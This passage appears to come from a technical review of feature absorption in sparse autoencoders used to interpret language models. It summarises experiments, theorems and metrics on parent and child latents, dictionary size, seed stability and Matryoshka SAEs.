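An ordinary SAE can lower its loss by keeping a parent latent inactive whenever a child latent is active. The earlier example with perpendicular directions shows why. "Animal" adds (1, 0) and "dog" adds (0, 1), so a sentence about a sparrow gives (1, 0) and one about a dog gives (1, 1). The table compares two dictionaries with two latents each.

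| Dictionary | Directions of the latents | Active latents on the dog sentence | Summed activation on the dog sentence | Summed activation on the sparrow sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Absorbed | (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |

Both dictionaries rebuild both sentences exactly, so only the sparsity penalty distinguishes them. The separate dictionary needs an activation of 1 from each latent to rebuild (1, 1), for a total of 2. In the absorbed dictionary, the second latent points in that direction, so an activation of √2 ≈ 1.41 from that latent alone is enough. If 10% of sentences mention an animal and 2% mention a dog, absorption lowers the average summed activation from 0.12 to 0.108.

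A ReLU encoder can produce this pattern. If the animal latent has the reading vector (1, −1), its activation is 1 on the sparrow sentence and 0 on the dog sentence.

Training can also get there in small steps. If the dog latent takes over a share δ of the animal direction, the summed activation on a dog sentence is

(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²).

This decreases as δ increases, from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and 1.41 at δ = 1. A top-k SAE has no sparsity penalty, but absorption frees one of its k active latents to represent another feature, which lowers the reconstruction error.

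### What the parent latent misses

The animal latent's recall is the share of animal sentences on which it is active, which equals 1 minus the share that child latents have absorbed. In this example, dogs make up 20% of the animal sentences, so recall is 80%. If child latents absorbed 90% of the animal sentences, recall would be 10%.

The latent's activations do not reveal the gap, because every sentence that activates it mentions an animal. Researchers usually interpret a latent by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly, so they would label this one "animal" and have no reason to suspect that it does not activate on dogs. They would need to test it on a separate collection of animal sentences to find the gap.

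If every animal has its own latent, the parent latent is never active and only the narrow latents remain. Absorption can therefore end in feature splitting.

### The first-letter experiment

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024). They first trained SAEs with four latents on artificial vectors built from four perpendicular features. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. They then made one feature, active on 5% of inputs, occur only with another, active on 25%. The SAE learned the absorbed dictionary, which implies 80% recall for the parent latent.

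The effect was weaker when the nesting was looser. When the parent's strength varied a little, the parent latent did not always switch off on inputs with the child. It activated at 0.22 when the parent's true strength was 1, and at 0 when it was 0.75. The child latent always adds the parent direction in a fixed proportion, so the parent latent supplies any remaining parent strength. When the parent was absent from 5% of the inputs with the child, the parent latent's activation on inputs with both was 0.67. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption.

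For a test on a real language model, the researchers needed a parent feature with a known correct answer for every token, so they chose the token's first letter. The token "short" always starts with S, so "starts with S" is the parent and "short" is the child. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts that asked for a token's first letter, and trained linear probes to read the letter from the activation vector. They then searched Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind released for this family of models, for the latent that best matched each probe. No SAE's latents identified letters as well as the probes did.

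In layer 3, latent 6510 appeared to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score was 0.81, which would mean a recall of 68% if it made no false detections. It did not activate on "short", although the model could spell the word. Latent 1085 did activate on "short", "SHORT" and similar tokens. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but its activation was about five times as large, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

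Chanin and colleagues then set each latent's activation to zero, one at a time, and measured how much the model's preference for the correct letter fell. On "short", latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. When they removed only the probe's direction from this latent and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. The model was therefore using the "starts with S" component of the "short" latent to answer the question.

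### Measuring how often it happens

To measure absorption across many SAEs, Chanin and colleagues used the following procedure:

1. Find the latents that detect a letter. If adding another latent raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, count it as part of the detector. This allows for harmless splits, such as separate latents for "L" and "l".
2. Collect the tokens on which all these latents are silent but the probe gives the right letter.
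3. For each of these tokens, estimate which latent has the largest effect on the model's answer.
4. Count the token as absorbed if that latent's effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0 and its direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds for Gemma and some they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in wider dictionaries and in sparser ones. The two-feature calculation suggests why. A child can absorb its parent only if the child has its own latent, and a wider dictionary has room for more children. Peng and colleagues expect the rate to fall with width once dictionaries are much larger.

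The procedure probably underestimates absorption because it misses cases where several latents share the parent's direction or where the parent latent is only weakened. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer.

In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined 36 other SAEs for Gemma-2-2B on about 169,000 tokens from the same task. For each letter or longer prefix, they chose the least frequently active latent that covered at least 70% of its tokens. In one top-k SAE with about 4,000 latents, the latent for S was inactive on 682 tokens beginning with S. Of these, 306 activated a latent for the fragment "st", which was also active on "estanding".

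They report that 99.99% of absorbing latents are not nested under the parent latent. This follows largely from the definition of absorption, since a latent that is active where the parent is inactive cannot be fully nested under it. They also find, more informatively, that about half of the tokens that activate absorbing latents do not start with the letter. Many of these latents represent a word together with its translations, such as "home", "hogar" and "hjem". This suggests that the absorbing latent often represents a concept that overlaps with the parent, rather than a true child.

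Absorption also depended on how many latents could be active. As this number grew, the parent latent became more likely to be active when the child latent was, with the probability rising from 0.41 to 0.91 and then to 0.99. But at the last stage the latents had become polysemantic. Chanin and colleagues had found a similar trade-off, in which letter latents had few false detections but low recall in sparser SAEs, and high recall but many false detections in denser ones. Changing the sparsity therefore reduces one problem but worsens another, which is one reason researchers have tried building the nesting into the SAE instead.

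### What an optimal dictionary can contain

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives a general condition that explains why nested latents are unstable. The condition applies to an idealised SAE that has the usual loss and unit-length directions, but can choose any non-negative activations for each input instead of computing them with an encoder. No small change to an optimal dictionary's activations and directions can lower this loss.

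Suppose the animal and dog latents have directions separated by an angle θ, and we shift a small share δ of the animal direction into the dog latent. On a dog sentence, the animal latent's activation falls by δ and the dog latent's rises by about δ cos θ. The sum of the two activations therefore falls by about δ(1 − cos θ), unless the directions are identical, in which case it doesn't change.

This swap has no downside only if "dog" never occurs without "animal". On a text about a hot dog, the changed dog latent would add an unwanted animal component, and the animal latent would need a negative activation to cancel it. The SAE could avoid negative values by raising the animal latent's activation on every input and correcting with the offset, but that would usually increase the sparsity penalty by more than the swap reduces it.

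For two latents, Dorrell's condition compares 1 − cos θ with the second latent's activation divided by its average over all inputs. On the inputs where the first latent is off, this ratio has a lowest and a highest value, and 1 − cos θ must lie between them. The same must be true with the latents swapped. The table applies the condition to four pairs of latents, where each latent has an activation of 1 when active.

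| Pair | Second latent while the first is off | First latent while the second is off | Can they be perpendicular (1 − cos θ = 1)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Animal" (10%) and "dog" (2%, only with "animal") | Always 0 | 0 to 10 | No |
| "Question" (10%) and "dog" (2%), independent | 0 to 50 | 0 to 10 | Yes |
| "Animal other than a dog" (8%) and "dog" (2%), never together | 0 to 50 | 0 to 12.5 | Yes |
| Two features of which exactly one is always active (50% each) | Always 2 | Always 2 | No |

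In the first row, 1 − cos θ would have to be 0, so the parent and child would need the same direction. Strictly nested latents with different directions are therefore never optimal. Independent latents pass because when one is off, the other can still take any of its usual values. Mutually exclusive latents also pass if they are at right angles and some inputs activate none of them.

Absorption produces the third row by turning "animal" and "dog" into two exclusive categories, "animal other than a dog" and "dog". Dorrell therefore treats absorption as a form of splitting in which one of the narrow latents represents everything the others leave out.

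With more than two latents, the condition requires that, for each latent, the list of 1 − cos θ values between it and every latent be a weighted average of the scaled activation patterns that occur while that latent is off.

Features that a small dictionary leaves out can still affect the latents it has. If a dictionary has a "dog" latent but no "labrador" latent, and labradors are always dogs, an optimal "dog" latent must include some of the labrador direction.

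Dorrell tested the pairwise condition on an SAE trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. On the kind of web text the SAE was trained on, none of 14 million pairs of latents violated the condition. On French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, some pairs violated it, and these tended to be nested. For example, a latent for French loan words was active on French text whenever a certain grammatical latent was.

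The first result is consistent with the approximate containment that Cao and colleagues and others have measured, because latents can satisfy the condition even when they are nested on 95% of the child's inputs. For a rare child, one input on which it is active without the parent can be enough. Satisfying the condition does not rule out partial absorption either. In the experiment by Chanin and colleagues where the child sometimes occurred alone, the condition would allow two fully separate latents, but the trained SAE still mixed them.

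### When one latent replaces a family

In the cases so far, a child latent takes over its parent's direction. In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) consider the opposite outcome, in which one latent for a whole family replaces the latents for its children.

They assume that each child's vector is v + αrᵢ. Here v is the family direction, rᵢ is a difference direction specific to that child, and α is the size of the difference. All these directions have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. If k children are active on one input, their vectors add up. The cost is the squared reconstruction error plus λ for every active latent, which gives two main options:

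- With separate child latents, there is no error and k latents are active, so the cost is λk.
- With a single family latent, the reconstruction lacks all k difference vectors, so the cost is α²k + λ.

The family latent gives a lower loss than the child latents when λ is greater than α²k/(k − 1). If α is 0.5 and two children are active (k = 2), the threshold is 0.5. At λ = 0.4, the loss is 0.8 with the child latents and 0.9 with the family latent. At λ = 0.6, the losses are 1.2 and 1.1. With ten active children, the threshold falls to 0.28. With only one, the child latent always gives the lower loss, so the formula applies only when two or more siblings are active in the same activation vector.

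A third option is a family latent together with a latent for each difference vector, the kind of dictionary Park and colleagues recommend for animal, mammal and bird. It also rebuilds the input exactly, but it needs k + 1 active latents, one more than separate child latents. It is therefore never the sparsest option, however well it matches the structure of the data.

*HiPACE* reports that the formula was accurate to within about 5% in 30 artificial settings. That test compared the calculated costs of the two options, so it mainly checks the algebra. In a separate test, trained top-k SAEs switched between the two options within one step of the predicted sparsity in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, which had the largest families, the SAEs kept a parent latent alongside latents for the differences.

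The results for a real model, Pythia-160m, are mixed. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues preregistered a prediction that, among 50 families of words from WordNet, those with a higher threshold would collapse less often. They measured collapse by the share of a family's words that had the same most active latent. They expected a correlation of −0.6 or lower between threshold and collapse, but found +0.41. The measure turned out to depend mostly on family size, because one latent can more easily be the most active for a large share of the words in a small family.

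They then developed another measure, the gap between how closely the SAE's directions match the family direction and how closely they match the children's directions. After controlling for family size, the gap's correlation with the threshold was −0.68 in layer 6 and −0.93 in layer 11. When they tested new families without changing the method, the correlations were −0.61 and −0.91. Randomly assembled families did not reproduce these values.

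The second test is good evidence that the SAE's directions reflect real word families, but weaker evidence for the formula. With family size held constant, the threshold varies mainly with how much siblings differ from each other, so the correlations provide little information about the number of active children. The SAEs also use a top-k rule, so there was no λ to vary. Adding the family direction or a child direction to the model's activations increased its preference for the family's name by the same amount, so the tests do not isolate a separate parent feature.

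### When training finds neither parent nor child

The calculations above describe the dictionaries with the lowest loss, but training may not find them. Plascencia (2026) tested this in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, using an experiment proposed by the mathematician Lionel Levine. The aim was to map when an SAE recovers nested features and when it merges them.

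The artificial data had 256 features with random directions in 64 dimensions. Each feature was active on one input in 32, except nested children, which could be active only when their parent was and were active on one input in 1,024. Plascencia varied the share of nested pairs, the sparsity penalty and the number of latents. He trained 200 SAEs as specified and another 3,300 with a faster, more common method.

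None of the 3,500 SAEs recovered all the features, and none had a latent that merged exactly two of them. In the 200 main runs, the SAEs rebuilt the activation vectors almost perfectly, but activated 12 to 28 times as many latents as there were active features. For a typical feature, the closest latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.47 to 0.73. Doubling the training time in one setting made almost no difference. Doubling the number of latents from 256 to 512 raised the share of features with a close match from 0.1% to 3.6%.

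Nesting had little effect, even when every feature belonged to a nested pair. But nested children were also 32 times rarer, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of nesting and rarity.

These results do not contradict the evidence for absorption. Chanin and colleagues used four perpendicular features in their artificial data, whereas Plascencia's data had about eight features active at a time, with overlapping directions. When we read one feature's strength along its own direction, the others typically cause an error of about 0.54, compared with a true strength between 1 and 2. Plascencia lists this crowding as one possible explanation. He also counts a latent as a merge only if it lies within 0.05 of a weighted sum of exactly two feature directions, so a latent that mixes many features does not count.

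The results show that a proof about the best dictionary may not describe a trained one. Levine proved that merging is optimal for two nested features with an ideal encoder, but merging did not appear in Plascencia's larger problem.

### What counts as absorption

These papers use the word for different outcomes, or test related ones:

| Source | What counts | What happens to the parent latent |
|---|---|---|
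| Chanin and colleagues | A narrower latent supplies the parent's direction on some inputs | It is silent on those inputs |
| Zhang, Lin and colleagues | Another latent is active on inputs that the parent latent misses, even if it is not a true child | It is silent on those inputs |
| *HiPACE* | One family direction replaces separate child directions | It remains, and the child latents disappear |
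| Plascencia (called merging) | One latent's direction combines exactly two features | It may or may not remain |

The differences affect what a remedy has to achieve. An SAE that keeps a separate latent for every child passes the test in *HiPACE*, but its parent latent may still fail to activate on most inputs that contain the parent feature. *HiPACE* also describes Chanin and colleagues' measure as testing whether a child latent fails to activate on some inputs, but it tests whether the parent's latents fail to activate.

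### Different features, same dictionary

A flat list of latents is not evidence that the network's own features are flat, because a network with nested features and one with flat features can produce the same activations. Suppose that in one network "animal" adds (1, 0) and "dog" adds (0, 1), and "dog" occurs only with "animal". In a second network, "animal other than a dog" adds (1, 0) and "dog" adds (1, 1), the two never occur together, and there is no general "animal" feature. Both networks produce the same activation vector for every sentence, so the same training produces the same dictionary. Its two mutually exclusive latents fit both networks equally well, even though they look like a direct description of the second.

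SAEs can also suggest a hierarchy where none exists. Zhang, Lin and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial clusters of points, none of which was a parent or child of another. For each cluster, they marked out the region where all the latents shared by that cluster were active. The regions for clusters near the centre covered 92 to 95% of the neighbouring clusters further out, while the regions for the outer clusters covered only 70 to 73% of the inner ones. This made the inner clusters look like parents of the outer ones, but the pattern came only from the clusters' positions and the shape of the latents' active regions.

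To tell such cases apart, researchers need to test what the rest of the network uses. In the first-letter experiment, removing the "starts with S" direction from the "short" latent removed that latent's effect on the answer. This is evidence that the model relied on a direction shared by words that start with S, even though the SAE had divided it among several latents.

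## Whether larger dictionaries recover both parents and children

Absorption becomes more common as dictionaries grow, but Peng and colleagues expect a flat dictionary to regain its parent latents once it is large enough. They base this on a general theory of atoms.

### The postulate and the uniqueness theorem

The theory starts from f(x) = Az(x) and adds two conditions. First, z(x) has at most K positive entries and no negative ones. (K is the network's own limit, and k is the number of latents that an SAE may activate.) Second, the directions in A have length 1 and satisfy

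‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for some fixed γ > 0 and every list v with at most 2K nonzero entries. This is a stricter version of the earlier condition that every group of 2K directions is linearly independent. It ensures that inputs with clearly different features also have clearly different activation vectors.

Peng and colleagues proved that this description is unique if the features are rich enough. Richness means that every combination of K atoms occurs, and that their strengths vary too freely to fit into a finite number of lower-dimensional slices. Suppose there are 1,000 atoms, with 10 active on each input. The theorem then has three consequences for any other dictionary that meets the condition on directions and rebuilds every vector exactly:

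- It must activate at least 10 latents on some inputs.
- If it has 1,000 latents and activates at most 10, it is the atomic dictionary in a different order.
- If it has 999 latents or fewer, it must activate at least 20 on some inputs.

Their informal example is a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents one word for the pair. To describe a tree without a sidewalk, they need a second word that cancels the sidewalk. The combined word therefore saves nothing once trees and sidewalks also appear separately.

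The theorem does not cover dictionaries that have more latents than there are atoms and activate K or more of them.

### What a small dictionary recovers

Real dictionaries probably have fewer latents than the network has atoms, and they rebuild activation vectors only approximately. The recovery principle applies to this case and assumes that the SAE activates K latents, that its error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible for its size, and that, for any two atoms, each regularly occurs without the other.

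Rank the atoms by prevalence, and let T(m) be the sum of the prevalences of all atoms after the m-th. This sum is the tail mass. A dictionary with m latents recovers atom i if

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m),

where pᵢ is the atom's prevalence and C is a constant that doesn't depend on m. Recovery means that one latent has nearly the atom's direction and is active on nearly the same inputs. The tail mass matters because a dictionary could represent the m most common atoms perfectly and ignore the rest. The error of the best dictionary is therefore at most K times the tail mass, and misrepresenting an atom that is much more common than the whole tail would cost more than that.

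For example, suppose the prevalence of the i-th atom is proportional to 1/i². The tail mass is then roughly proportional to 1/m, so the condition becomes 1/i² ≥ C/m, or i ≤ √(m/C). The table gives the number of atoms that meet the condition when C is 10, both for this example and for a slower decline in prevalence.

| Latents m | Atoms recovered, prevalence proportional to 1/i² | Atoms recovered, prevalence proportional to 1/i^1.5 |
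|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 20 | 2 |
| 131,072 | 114 | 6 |

In the first case, a dictionary with 32 times as many latents recovers 5.7 times as many atoms, so the recovered atoms make up a smaller share of the dictionary.

With eight active atoms, the constant in the proof exceeds 10¹⁹⁰, so the theorem supports the direction of the trend but gives no guarantee for any dictionary small enough to train. Peng and colleagues call the guarantee fairly weak and report that SAEs trained on artificial data recovered a much larger share of the atoms than it ensures. In one set of runs, the data had 1,024 families of nested atoms in 512 dimensions, with eight atoms active at a time. Between 92% and 99% of the latents in each smaller dictionary had a counterpart with similar activations in every larger one.

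Plascencia's SAEs, by contrast, failed to recover the features in artificial data that also had about eight features active at a time. His vectors had only 64 dimensions, so two random directions typically overlapped by about 0.125, compared with 0.044 in 512 dimensions. Recovery in practice may therefore depend on how much the feature directions in a layer overlap.

### Why the parent should return

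Nested features break the assumption that each atom regularly occurs without any other given atom, because "dog" never occurs without "animal". Peng and colleagues proved a separate theorem for families with one parent and two children, in which exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. A dictionary recovers a whole family if the parent's prevalence is at least C times the combined prevalence of all families after the first m/3. The theorem covers when each feature is active but not the feature's direction.

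Their example is a family with the parent "pet" and the children "dog" and "cat". Let the three directions be (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), in that order. If the strengths vary, texts about dogs fill the plane of the first two directions, and texts about cats fill the plane of the first and third. An SAE needs two latents to cover each plane. If it has only three latents for the family, the planes must share one, and that latent must lie on the line where they meet, which is the "pet" direction.

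With only one latent, that latent points mostly along "pet" and is active on the whole family. With two, the latents become "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and neither is active on both dog and cat text. As the dictionary grows, the parent should therefore appear, disappear and then return. Peng and colleagues call the middle stage mesoscale feature splitting.

The argument depends on the strengths varying. If every dog text is (1, 1, 0) and every cat text is (1, 0, 1), two latents rebuild both exactly with one active at a time, and a third latent doesn't improve the reconstruction. If a dog text can also be (2, 1, 0), the closest the "pet plus dog" latent can get alone is (1.5, 1.5, 0), with a squared error of 0.5. A separate "pet" latent removes that error if the SAE can activate two latents at once. Chanin and colleagues found a related effect in artificial data, where the absorbed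 parent latent became partly active again once the parent's strength varied.

### Dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector for uses such as search. They embedded about 90 million texts and trained top-k SAEs in nine sizes, raising k from 32 in the smallest to 128 in the largest.

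The first test was whether latents persist as dictionaries grow. Two latents matched if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and each latent could have only one partner. In the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 73% of latents for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had a match in every larger dictionary. The table gives the Gemini results for three sizes, along with two controls.

| Latents | Matched in every larger dictionary | The same, after raising the smaller dictionary's k to 128 | Matched in a same-size dictionary with a different random seed |
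|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 303 (59%) | 221 (43%) | 470 (92%) |
| 4,096 | 2,974 (73%) | 2,405 (59%) | 3,564 (87%) |
| 32,768 | 15,881 (48%) | 12,893 (39%) | 17,856 (54%) |

More prevalent latents were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts, although this relation was weaker in the smallest dictionaries.

The second test compared dictionaries of 16,384 latents trained on five different collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of the directions matched across collections. For principal components, the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, at most 15% matched, and usually about 1%. Some of the collections overlap, which probably raises the higher SAE figures. Principal components are also a weak baseline, because those with similar variance can rotate freely within the space they share.

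In the third test, which was about nesting, Peng and colleagues looked for the latent that best identified each category in three hierarchies: the first letters of words, the locations of cities, and the classification of species. They chose each latent using half of the data and scored it on the other half. At every level of all three hierarchies, the average score was highest in one of the two largest dictionaries.

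The letter "a" shows the predicted dip. The table gives what share of the words with each beginning activated the best latent for "starts with a" in the Gemini dictionaries.

| Latents | k | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The dictionary with 2,048 latents had separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as", and each of their directions included part of the "a" direction. The largest dictionary had these narrower latents and also a single latent for almost all words starting with "a".

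However, k also rose fourfold between the second and third rows. When Peng and colleagues retrained dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 32,768 latents with k at 128, the dip disappeared. They conclude that feature splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active latents. The parent's return is therefore weak evidence that increasing dictionary size alone recovers parents. It better supports the idea that a flat dictionary can hold a parent and its children together when enough latents are allowed to be active.

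The geography test is less direct than the letter test. To detect continents, Peng and colleagues had to embed the question "what continent is [city] in", because no dictionary reliably identified the continent otherwise. They used a different question for countries. The scores therefore don't show that "France" and "Europe" are active together on the same text.

A search of the largest Gemini dictionary for nested latents found 114,762 parent–child pairs, including a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns. A pair qualified if the parent was active on at least about 70% of the texts where the child was active, which means many of these parents could still be partly absorbed.

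### Different seeds

An SAE starts training from random weights, so a different random seed can lead to different latents. If SAEs recover a network's atoms, the seed should make little difference. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested this by training pairs of SAEs with different seeds on the same activation vectors in the same order. Only 42% of latents matched in dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Pythia-160M, and 30% in dictionaries of 131,000 for Llama 3 8B. When nine SAEs were trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight.

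Some of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its cosine similarity with its assigned partner in the other dictionary was only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activation space rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

The recovery principle allows the share of latents that match across seeds to fall as dictionaries grow, so a low share does not by itself contradict it. In the Gemini dictionaries, the share fell from 87% at 4,096 latents to 54% at 32,768, while the number of matched latents rose fivefold. But the theory gives no reason to regard the roughly 15,000 unmatched latents in the larger dictionary as atoms.

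In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) examined the unmatched latents more closely. They trained 96 top-k SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on layer 7 of GPT-2, varying only the SAEs' initial weights. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The stable share fell sharply when they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, so SAE training does not produce stable latents from any activations whatsoever.

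The unstable latents were active less than half as often as the stable ones, which fits the recovery principle's emphasis on prevalence. Removing them also did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents to make up for their lower frequency. Even with longer training, about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

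As a group, however, the unstable latents of one run covered much the same region of the activation space as those of another. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, placing 20 of the features in a single plane. The SAEs found the other 80 almost every time. They also found the plane, but latents for the 20 features in it reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, which violates the atomic postulate, so the theory's guarantees do not apply here. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that unstable latents in real models may have other causes too.

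Raising k can bring back a lost parent, but it can also make the rest of the dictionary less reproducible across seeds. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between seeds at higher k. In GPT-2, raising k from 32 to 80 increased the unstable share from 5% to 12% and lowered the stable share from 62% to 50%. The theorems require k to equal K, but nobody knows K for a real network.

SAEs with a sparsity penalty were much more stable than top-k SAEs. In those with about 62 active latents, only 0.3% of latents were unstable, but they explained less of the variance (83%, compared with 89% for a top-k SAE with 64 active latents). This stability doesn't prove that the latents are atoms, because the penalty favours absorption, and SAEs with different seeds could learn the same absorbed latents.

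### Canonical units

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether any dictionary size gives the right list of features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones).

Researchers tested completeness by adding latents from larger dictionaries to smaller ones trained on layer 8 of GPT-2. Adding latents that resembled none in the smaller dictionary usually reduced its error. One such latent responded to "make sure", and its nearest matches in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. Of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary, 657 had no close match in a dictionary of 768. The small dictionaries were therefore incomplete, as the recovery principle also predicts.

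The test of atomicity is a greater challenge to the theory. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 latent directions of a large dictionary, treating each direction as an activation vector. This meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It split the "Einstein" latent into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of such parts, a language model picked the matching latent out of five options 73% of the time.

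This does not settle whether "Einstein" is an atom. A child's direction can overlap with its parent's even if the child is not just a combination of broader features. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the remaining 45% could include something specific to Einstein.

Leask and colleagues also give a general reason to expect latents that represent combinations of features, even when the features are not nested. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, can describe any coloured shape with two active, while nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", can describe it with one active. A sparsity penalty therefore favours the nine combinations once the dictionary is large enough to include them.

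As in the pet example, this argument assumes fixed strengths. If "blue" has strength 2 and "square" has strength 1, the "blue square" latent leaves a squared error of 0.5. Combinations are then sparser but less accurate, so whether a dictionary learns them depends on the sparsity setting. Leask and colleagues used the same penalty for all their GPT-2 dictionaries. The largest had 128 times as many latents as the smallest, but the average number active rose only from 35 to 44. If the atomic theory is right, we should expect large dictionaries with so few active latents to learn combinations. The results therefore show that enlarging a dictionary at nearly constant sparsity does not lead to canonical units, but they don't rule out that a higher k would.

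### One latent for every ray

Dorrell considers what happens when an SAE with a sparsity penalty can have as many latents as it needs. Suppose two latents with different directions are active on the same activation vector. A single latent in the vector's direction can reconstruct it equally well with a smaller total activation, as in the absorption example, so the SAE can lower its loss by adding that latent.

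In the limit of a large dictionary, each ray of data gets its own latent, where a ray is a half-line that starts at the SAE's learned offset. If the offset is zero, the vectors (1, 1) and (2, 2) lie on one ray and can share a latent, but (2, 1) needs another. Vectors very close to the offset need no latent. When Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points arranged in a cross, only four were ever active, one for each arm.

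In this limit the dictionary would not recover the parent, because "animal" would have a latent only for vectors that lie exactly on its own ray, and every mixture of "animal" with something else would have a separate latent. Real dictionaries are far from this limit. The activation vectors in their training data could lie on nearly as many rays as there are vectors, and even the largest dictionaries have far fewer latents than that.

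The opposite predictions for large dictionaries come from different assumptions:

| Assumption | Recovery theorem for families | "Blue square" argument | Wide-dictionary limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengths of features that are active together | Vary freely | Fixed | Any |
| Cost of activating latents | None, up to K latents | Rises with each active latent | Rises with the sum of the activations |
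| Small groups of linearly dependent latents | Excluded | Allowed | Allowed |
| Dictionary size | At most the number of atoms | More than the number of features | Up to one latent per ray |

As the third row shows, Peng and colleagues consider only learned dictionaries that meet the same condition on directions as the atoms. Ordinary training does not enforce this condition. A dictionary with many latents in one plane, one for each ray, violates it. Under a top-k rule, if such a dictionary and the atoms both rebuilt every vector exactly, the loss would not favor either one.

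### From text embeddings to chat models

Peng and colleagues suggest testing the theory next on the hidden layers of language models. The results there may differ from those for text embeddings. An embedding has to summarise a whole text, so it helps to represent both "animal" and "dog". A hidden layer of a chat model produces a vector for each token, and that vector also has to carry the information later layers need to predict the next token. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation, which matter less to the meaning of a text.

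The evidence from hidden layers supports only part of the theory. The large stable core in GPT-2 is consistent with atoms, and stability increased in its later layers. Paulo and Belrose found a 42% match for Pythia, lower than the 54% for Gemini embeddings with equally large dictionaries, but their test was stricter because it also compared the encoder's reading vectors. None of these seed studies tested whether a lost parent returns.

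The closest comparison for parents is the first-letter task that Chanin and colleagues used on Gemma-2-2B. They found more absorption in wider dictionaries, whereas the latent for "a" in the Gemini embeddings recovered at the largest size. The wider Gemma dictionaries may still have been in the middle range where Peng and colleagues expect parents to disappear, or hidden layers may behave differently from embeddings. An experiment on one hidden layer of a chat model could separate these explanations by independently varying the dictionary size and the number of active latents, k. If a latent for "animal" became active on dog sentences again as the dictionary grew at a fixed k, that would support the claim about size. If it returned only when k rose, k would be the more likely cause.

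## Methods that build nesting into the dictionary

An ordinary SAE can lower its loss by keeping its "animal" latent inactive on sentences about dogs. Researchers have tried to prevent this by changing the loss, the encoder or the layout of the dictionary. Most of these designs require only a few sizes to be chosen in advance, but one requires the complete tree of concepts.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and require the first ones to work without the rest. Their Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, computes all latent activations once. It then rebuilds the activation vector several times, each time from a longer part of the list. If h is the activation vector and ĥ(m) is the version rebuilt from the first m latents, the loss is

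L = ‖h − ĥ(m₁)‖² + ‖h − ĥ(m₂)‖² + … + ‖h − ĥ(mₙ)‖².

In the main experiment, the list had 65,536 latents, and the partial dictionaries ended at latents 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720.

To see why this discourages absorption, suppose that "animal" has the direction (1, 0) and a latent in the smallest dictionary, while "dog" has a latent only in a larger one. A dog sentence has the vector (1, 1). If the animal latent is inactive on it, the smallest dictionary reconstructs nothing and its squared error is 2. If the animal latent is active with strength 1, the error is 1. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the smallest dictionary's squared error on every dog sentence, a penalty that a flat SAE doesn't have.

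This protection works only between groups. If "animal" and "dog" are both among the first 2,048 latents, every term of the loss includes both, and the dog latent can absorb the animal direction as before. The researcher must choose the group sizes without knowing where the broad features end. Bussmann and colleagues tried drawing new sizes at random for each training batch, which removes the fixed boundaries, but the scores were similar or slightly worse.

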